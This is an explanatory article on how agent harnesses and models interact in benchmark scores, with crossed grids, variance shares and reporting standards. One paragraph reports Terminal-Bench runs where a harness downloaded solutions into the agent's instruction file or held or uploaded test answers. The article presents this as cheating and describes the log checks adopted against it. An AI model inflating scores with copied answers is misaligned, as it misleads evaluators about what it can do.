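To estimate the upper limit of each model's abilities, an evaluator needs the best harness for that model, even if that makes the environments different. METR made this kind of check when it tried Claude Code and Codex, and it found no clear gain over its own harnesses. The same reasoning applies to the rest of the environment. Terminal-Bench 3.0 allows internet access on the grounds that agents show their abilities best with their full set of tools. By contrast, *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, as adapted by the British government's AI Security Institute, uses one simple agent with prompts modelled on Terminus 2. That setup is convenient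 for comparing models, but an evaluator estimating the upper limit would have to try others as well.

Ramp's figures give three different answers about the same two models:

| Question | GPT-6.1 Terra, % | Claude Opus 5.5, % | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which does better in the shared bash-only harness? | 60.6 | 71.2 | Opus by 10.6 |
| Which does better in its native harness? | 70.4 | 67.8 | Terra by 2.6 |
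| Which has the better of its two scores? | 70.4 | 71.2 | Opus by 0.8 |

The last row estimates each model's upper limit from only two harnesses, and a third might raise either score. Testers can never show that no better harness exists, so when they report a low result, they should also report what they tried and how much effort they put into it.

Taking the highest of several scores also selects for luck. The tester can reduce this bias by choosing the harness on one set of tasks and measuring the model on another. Unequal effort is harder to correct, since a model tested with ten harnesses has had more chances at a high score than a model tested with two. Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* leaderboard keeps only the score from each model's best harness, so models that attract more submissions have an advantage.

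The highest score may also result from an error or cheating. Terminal-Bench's integrity update for its 2.0 leaderboard reported that ForgeCode, the harness with the highest Opus 4.6 score in the list above, had in several runs downloaded a solution from the internet and put it in the agent's instruction file. The team changed those results to zero. It also removed one harness that contained encrypted solutions and another that had uploaded the test files, which its developer called an accident. The team now requires full logs of every successful attempt and uses a model to check them for cheating. A safety evaluator who searches for the best harness needs the same checks, because a score inflated by copied answers doesn't measure what the model could do on a new task.

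## Every model in every harness

A ranking of models in one shared harness may not hold in another. A crossed design tests this by running every model in every harness. The smallest version has two models and two harnesses, and its four scores are enough to estimate the model effect, the harness effect and the interaction between them.

Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Bench*, tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 simulated office and software tasks, with partial credit for incomplete work. Four of their 70 average scores form a 2×2 grid:

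| Average score | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 68.7 | 69.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 60.0 | 69.5 |

Averaged over the two harnesses, DeepSeek leads by 4.1 points. Averaged over the two models, OpenCode leads by 4.9. To find the interaction, we compare DeepSeek's lead in one harness with its lead in the other:

$$(y_{1A} - y_{2A}) - (y_{1B} - y_{2B}) = (\gamma_{1A} - \gamma_{2A}) - (\gamma_{1B} - \gamma_{2B}) + \text{noise}$$

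DeepSeek leads by 8.7 points in Claude Code and trails by 0.5 in OpenCode, so the ranking reverses. Subtracting one gap from the other cancels the model and harness effects and leaves a difference of 9.2 points.

Interactions are harder to detect than differences between two scores because estimating them involves the noise of four scores. If a single run's score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the estimated interaction has a standard deviation of 3. With one run per model-harness pair, the true interaction would have to be about 8 points for a test to detect it 80% of the time. Four runs per pair would halve that figure and let the tester measure the noise directly.

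Zhang and colleagues regard the 2×2 grid as the smallest valid design. They require the same tasks, environment, grading, model settings and stopping rules throughout, and two harnesses that differ in a way likely to matter. Besides the variances and the number of ranking reversals, they ask testers to report partial eta squared:

$$\eta_p^2 = \frac{SS_{\text{interaction}}}{SS_{\text{interaction}} + SS_{\text{error}}}$$

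*SS* is a sum of squares, the total squared variation from one source. A value near 1 means the interaction is large compared with the noise. Small grids tend to give values that are too high. A large interaction doesn't always reverse a ranking, so Zhang and colleagues want reversals counted separately.

### The larger grids

Researchers have run larger grids on several kinds of work. *InfoOrgBench* (Ou, Ma and colleagues, 2026) had agents sort 36 to 60 short records into a hierarchy of folders. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) used professional tasks from 55 fields, many of which need desktop software. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) used questions that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Wang and colleagues' medical grid covers calculations, searches of patient records, data processing and web forms.

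| Study | Models and harnesses | Tasks | Runs per pair | Changing the model | Changing the harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ou and colleagues | 9 × 5 | 150 | 1 | Averages span about 27 points | Average effects all below 1 point |
| Yao and colleagues | 10 × 7 | 274 | 1 | Averages span 17.9 points | Averages span 7.2 points |
| Sun and colleagues | 14 models in one harness; 5 harnesses with one model and 3 with another | 152 | 1, or 3 for some | 16.8 points | 4.9 and 7.2 points |
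| Wang and colleagues | 5 × 5 | 107 | 3 | Most of the variance | With the interaction, about a quarter of the variance |
| Starace | 5 × 3 | 139 | 3 | – | Up to 28 points for one model |

Sun and colleagues varied the model and the harness separately instead of running a full grid. They compared models in OpenClaw (12 according to their text, 14 in their table), then compared harnesses with GPT-5.5 and with Claude Opus 4.7. They conclude that the choice of model produces roughly three times the spread of the choice of harness. That ratio is partly due to their testing more models than harnesses, because a range tends to grow with the number of entries. The standard deviation, which doesn't have this problem, is 4.9 points across models, 1.9 across harnesses with GPT-5.5 and 3.7 across harnesses with Opus 4.7. Scores therefore varied 2.5 times as much across models as across harnesses with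 GPT-5.5, and 1.3 times as much as across harnesses with Opus 4.7.

The same results table includes a pairing that the threefold ratio leaves out. GPT-5.4 passed 20.5% of tasks in OpenClaw but only 7.2% in Codex, while GPT-5.5 passed 21.1% in OpenClaw and 24.0% in Codex. If model and harness effects simply added up, GPT-5.4 would have gained the same 2.9 points in Codex as GPT-5.5 and scored 23.4%. This interaction is large, but it doesn't change the models' ranking, because GPT-5.5 leads in both harnesses. It may reflect a faulty setup rather than a lasting mismatch between GPT-5.4 and Codex. In either case, a tester who estimated GPT-5.4's Codex score by addition instead of measuring it would have been about 16 points too high.

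The table also shows how much a comparison of native harnesses can exaggerate a model's lead. GPT-5.5 in Codex beat Opus 4.7 in Claude Code by 10.8 points. Both models also ran in three other harnesses, where GPT-5.5 led by 6.0 points in OpenClaw, 4.6 in ALE-Claw (a simplified version of OpenClaw) and 0.3 in Cursor. These leads are imprecise with 152 tasks, but all three are well below 10.8.

### Why the grids disagree

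Much of the disagreement comes from which models and harnesses the researchers included. In the *Harness-Bench* scores, for example, leaving out a single model or harness changes the answer. The table below uses the equation given earlier to split the variation among the average scores. Each model-harness pair ran only once, so the last column includes run-to-run noise.

| Share of variation, % | Model | Harness | Interaction and noise |
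|---|---|---|---|
| All 10 models and 7 harnesses | 51 | 11 | 38 |
| Without Qwen3.8-27B | 71 | 11 | 17 |
| Also without Gemma-4-31B | 31 | 28 | 41 |
| Also without the harness Nanobot | 44 | 5 | 51 |

Removing Qwen3.8-27B more than halves the interaction share, mostly because this model scored only 25.9 in Goose and 34.3 in Nanobot, compared with 58 to 65 in the other five harnesses. In the Goose runs that Yao and colleagues inspected, Qwen called unavailable tools 69 times, and 68 of those calls were attempts to read a file. Other models read files through Goose's command line instead.

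Gemma-4-31B is much weaker than the other eight models, which are so close in ability that removing it cuts the model share from 71% to 31%. Nanobot is the weakest harness for most of those eight, and removing it cuts the harness share from 28% to 5%. One unusual harness also accounted for 98.9% of the variance among four harnesses in *AM-Bench* (2026), which tested how often agents ask for missing information.

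The *InfoOrgBench* models ranged from Claude Haiku 4.5 to GPT-6.1 Sol, so a large model effect was almost inevitable. GPT-6.1 Sol came first in all five harnesses, by a wide margin. Haiku 4.5 and MAI-Code-1.1-Flash had similar scores, and their order depended on the harness. Haiku led by about half a point in two harnesses and trailed by 0.5 to 3.8 points in the other three. Similarly, in *Harness-Bench*, GPT-5.6 Sol came first in six of the seven harnesses, but five different models came second in those six.

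The harness's effect also depends on the task. A harness has little opportunity to help or interfere when a model is sorting a few dozen short files, but more when tasks are long, files are large or tools are unreliable. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that, on safety tests, the interaction between harness and benchmark was about three times as large as the harness's average effect. A harness that made little difference on average could therefore still matter on a particular benchmark.

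If a single *Harness-Bench* score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, noise alone would account for about two thirds of the 41% in the table's third row. Yao and colleagues tested whether the apparent pairings were useful by choosing the best harness for each model on some tasks and then using it on others. Compared with using one good harness for every model, this changed the average score by no more than 0.14 points, but the share of tasks completed in full rose by 2.5 to 2.7 points. The interactions in average scores therefore had little practical value on new tasks, apart from failures such as Qwen's in Goose, which a good shared harness also avoids.

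More runs can reduce noise, but the effect of a harness can still depend on the model. In the later version of *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Zheng and colleagues averaged three runs per model-harness pair. Nanobot trailed the best harness by 10.3 points with Qwen 3.6-flash but by only 2.1 with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

Some published percentages can't be compared because they are shares of different totals. *Safety Under Scaffolding* attributes 0.5% of variance to the harness, whereas Wang and colleagues attribute about a quarter to the harness and its interaction. The first is a share of the variance in 60,112 individual outcomes, and the second is a share of the variance in scores averaged over tasks. Individual outcomes vary mostly because some tasks are harder than others. In Hardy and colleagues' data, differences in difficulty between tasks explain 33% of the variance, and differences between benchmarks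 explain another 26%. Averaging over the same tasks removes this variation, so the harness's share grows even if its effect on scores is the same.

### A planned test of the interaction

Most of these grid studies look for interactions after the runs are finished. Starace published the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick out a striking result afterwards.

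One of the grid's three harnesses is the simple ReAct loop, and the other two have a planning step. Planner-Actor-Rater divides the work among three roles that plan, act and review. Planner-then-executor has the model write a plan without using tools and then carry it out. Five models each attempted 53 easier and 86 harder GAIA questions three times in each harness. Of the 6,255 scheduled runs, 5,907 finished.

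Starace fitted two statistical models to the results. The first gave each language model and each harness a fixed effect on the odds of success, and the second added an interaction between the two. With five language models and three harnesses, the interaction adds (5 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 8 quantities to estimate. Including it improved the fit by far more than chance would explain (χ² = 83, p < 0.0001).

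The plan also predicted that stronger models would be less sensitive to the harness. The results support this only on the easier questions, and only within Anthropic's models:

| Gap between best and worst harness, points | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

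These figures exclude runs that failed because Anthropic's interface returned a value the testing software couldn't read. The fault mostly affected the two harnesses with a planning step. If the failed runs count as wrong answers, the gaps for Opus 4.7 become 13 and 14 points instead of 3 and 28. Excluding the failed runs is reasonable, since neither the model nor the harness design caused the error, but the 28-point figure depends on excluding them.

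The harnesses also had different tools. ReAct used a web browser and had no text editor, while the other two used a search tool, usually the model provider's own. Opus gained almost equally from the two planning harnesses, which shared the same tools, so the tools may explain most of its improvement over its ReAct result. But on the easier questions, Haiku answered only 22.6% correctly in planner-then-executor, clearly below its result in Planner-Actor-Rater, and the tools can't explain that difference. The experiment is strong evidence that these harnesses helped some models more than others, but weaker evidence about whether planning was the reason.

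### Public results as an incomplete grid

Testing every model in every harness is expensive because the number of pairs is the number of models times the number of harnesses. Based on the costs Sun and colleagues list, running all 14 models once in OpenClaw costs about $8,600. Running each model three times in each of five harnesses would cost roughly $130,000 at similar prices.

Public leaderboards already contain many model-harness pairs, and statistical methods can estimate the effects of the model and the harness even when some pairs are missing. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) tried this with 166 runs on SWE-bench Verified and 143 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. It measured ability in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of success, and adjusted for each task's difficulty.

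| Share of variance in ability, % | Model | Harness | Pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all runs | 53 | 38 | 9 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 35 runs with overlap | 81 | 14 | 5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all runs | 88 | 8 | 4 |

The first row is unreliable because 93 of the 111 models ran in only one harness, so the data can't separate the effects of those models from the effects of their harnesses. The second row uses only models that ran in at least two harnesses and harnesses that ran at least two models. It is still imprecise, with a 95% interval for the harness's share from 2% to 39%. Terminal-Bench gives more reliable results because more of its models and harnesses overlap.

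The models in these data were released over several years and differ greatly in ability, which raises the model's share. Two current models with similar scores would differ much less, so the 88% doesn't apply to a comparison between them. Among pairs of models run in the same two harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, the ranking reversed in 2 of 15 comparisons, both with small gaps. Some models still did unusually well or badly in a particular harness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result, 53%, in EPAM's harness, but GPT-4o scored 26% there, compared with 38% to 39% in two other harnesses.

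Bulut also predicted the scores of runs that he had left out of the analysis. When the model and the harness had both appeared in other pairings, his predictions were off by an average of 7.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 4.1 on Terminal-Bench. Errors of this size allow a rough estimate of a model's score, but they are too large to separate neighbours on a leaderboard. On SWE-bench Verified, averaging the same model's other runs worked about as well.

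Errors in the public files can also look like interactions between models and harnesses. Two SWE-bench files marked most or all tasks as failed, although the reported scores were 69.6% and 52.8%. Including them would have increased the estimated variance from model-harness pairings more than fivefold.

Some gaps in the grid are hard to fill because a company may not let rival models run in its product, or may not offer its own model elsewhere. Even a complete grid covers only the harnesses the tester chose, in the versions available at the time of testing. Results from five harnesses built on the same basic loop may agree closely and still poorly predict results in a different kind of harness.

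### Native plus one shared harness

Testers who can't afford a full grid have several cheaper options. The table compares them for five models from five companies.

| Design | Pairs to run | What it measures | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native harnesses only | 5 | Which product does best | How much comes from the model |
| One shared harness | 5 | Which model does best in that harness | Whether the order holds elsewhere |
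| Two shared harnesses | 10 | Model, harness and interaction in those two | How the models do in their native harnesses |
| Native plus one shared harness | 10 | The order of the products and the order in one harness | Why a model gains from its native harness |
| Five native harnesses and one shared, fully crossed | 30 | Model, harness and interaction in all six | Other harnesses |

Running each model in both its native harness and a shared one is usually the best of the cheaper designs because it answers two practical questions. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao et al., 2026) used this design to test whether agents gather the necessary evidence before taking actions such as issuing a refund. Each of five models attempted 656 cases three times in a harness associated with its developer and three times in a simple loop built in Inspect.

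| Cases solved, % | Native | Shared | Native minus shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 67.2 | 63.4 | +3.8 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 66.0 | 63.9 | +2.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.4 | 61.0 | +4.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 63.0 | 57.5 | +5.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.7 | 41.0 | −3.3 |

Nine of the ten pairs of models are ordered the same way in both columns. Opus 5 leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 1.8 points in native harnesses and 2.4 in the shared one, so the native comparison distorted that gap by only 0.6 points. Only Opus 5 and Qwen3.8-Flash switch order, and their gap is small in both columns.

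The last column can't show why four models gained from their native harness and one lost. As in any harness swap, each difference combines the harness effect with the interaction between model and harness. Each native harness ran only one model, so a generally good harness and one that particularly suits its own model would give the same result. GLM-5.2's loss may come from a weakness in its native harness, ZCode, or from a poor match between the model and ZCode. In ZCode, it judged proposed actions far better (97.7% against 77.9%) but completed fewer chains of dependent actions (12.1% against 22.0%).

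A tester can therefore start by running each model in its native harness and in a shared one, then spend the remaining budget on models whose order differs between the two rankings or whose scores are close. For Opus 5 and Qwen3.8-Flash, that would mean running each in the other's native harness, which adds only two model-harness pairs. In Ramp's test, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 would be the obvious candidates for extra runs.

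Bulut recommends a similar split for leaderboards, with every new model run in one reference harness and a few strong models run in every new harness. This takes far fewer runs than a full grid, but it can miss a bad pairing such as GPT-5.4 in Codex.

Testers can also save money by using fewer tasks. In Bulut's analysis, a program chose each SWE-bench task based on how the agent had done so far. After 25 tasks, it could estimate the score on all 500 to within 3.2 points on average. That would be accurate enough to find a pairing that fails badly. The tester could then run the full set on the pairs that matter.

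### What a report should disclose

Readers can judge any of these designs only if they know what ran. Zhang and colleagues propose a Harness Card, a standard description that would accompany every published score. It has seven parts:

| Part of the card | What it describes |
|---|---|
| Execution | The machine or container, its isolation, and limits on steps and tasks |
| Tools | The tools available, their formats and how they return errors |
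| Context | The window size, rules for shortening and retrieving history, and lasting memory |
| Scheduling | The agent's loop and the rules for retrying or escalating |
| Observability | The logs and other records that the harness saves |
| Verification | Checks on outputs, self-checks and detection of unusual behaviour |
| Governance | Permissions, limits on side effects and points that need human approval |

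Comparing two cards would show where the harnesses differ, but not how much each difference affects the score. An entry such as "access to files" would be too vague. The card should also include the harness's version number.

Besides describing the harness, a report comparing models should give each model's exact version and reasoning setting, and state whether it ran through its developer's own interface or a translation layer. It should also list every model-harness pair that ran, including failed ones, with the number of runs and the result on each task, so that readers can calculate flip rates and paired differences themselves. Yao and colleagues provide much of this: they give the version of all seven harnesses, the turn limit and the prices, and state that each pair attempted each task once.

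Researchers should also report how they treated errors. Starace gives results both with provider failures counted as wrong answers and with those runs excluded, so readers can see that this choice doubles Opus 4.7's gap on the harder questions.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that disclosure may not stop a company from picking the harness that makes its model look best. A card could describe the winning setup completely and still omit nine others that the company tried and dropped. The report should state how many setups the tester tried for each model, how the tester chose among them, and whether the final score comes from tasks that weren't used to make that choice.
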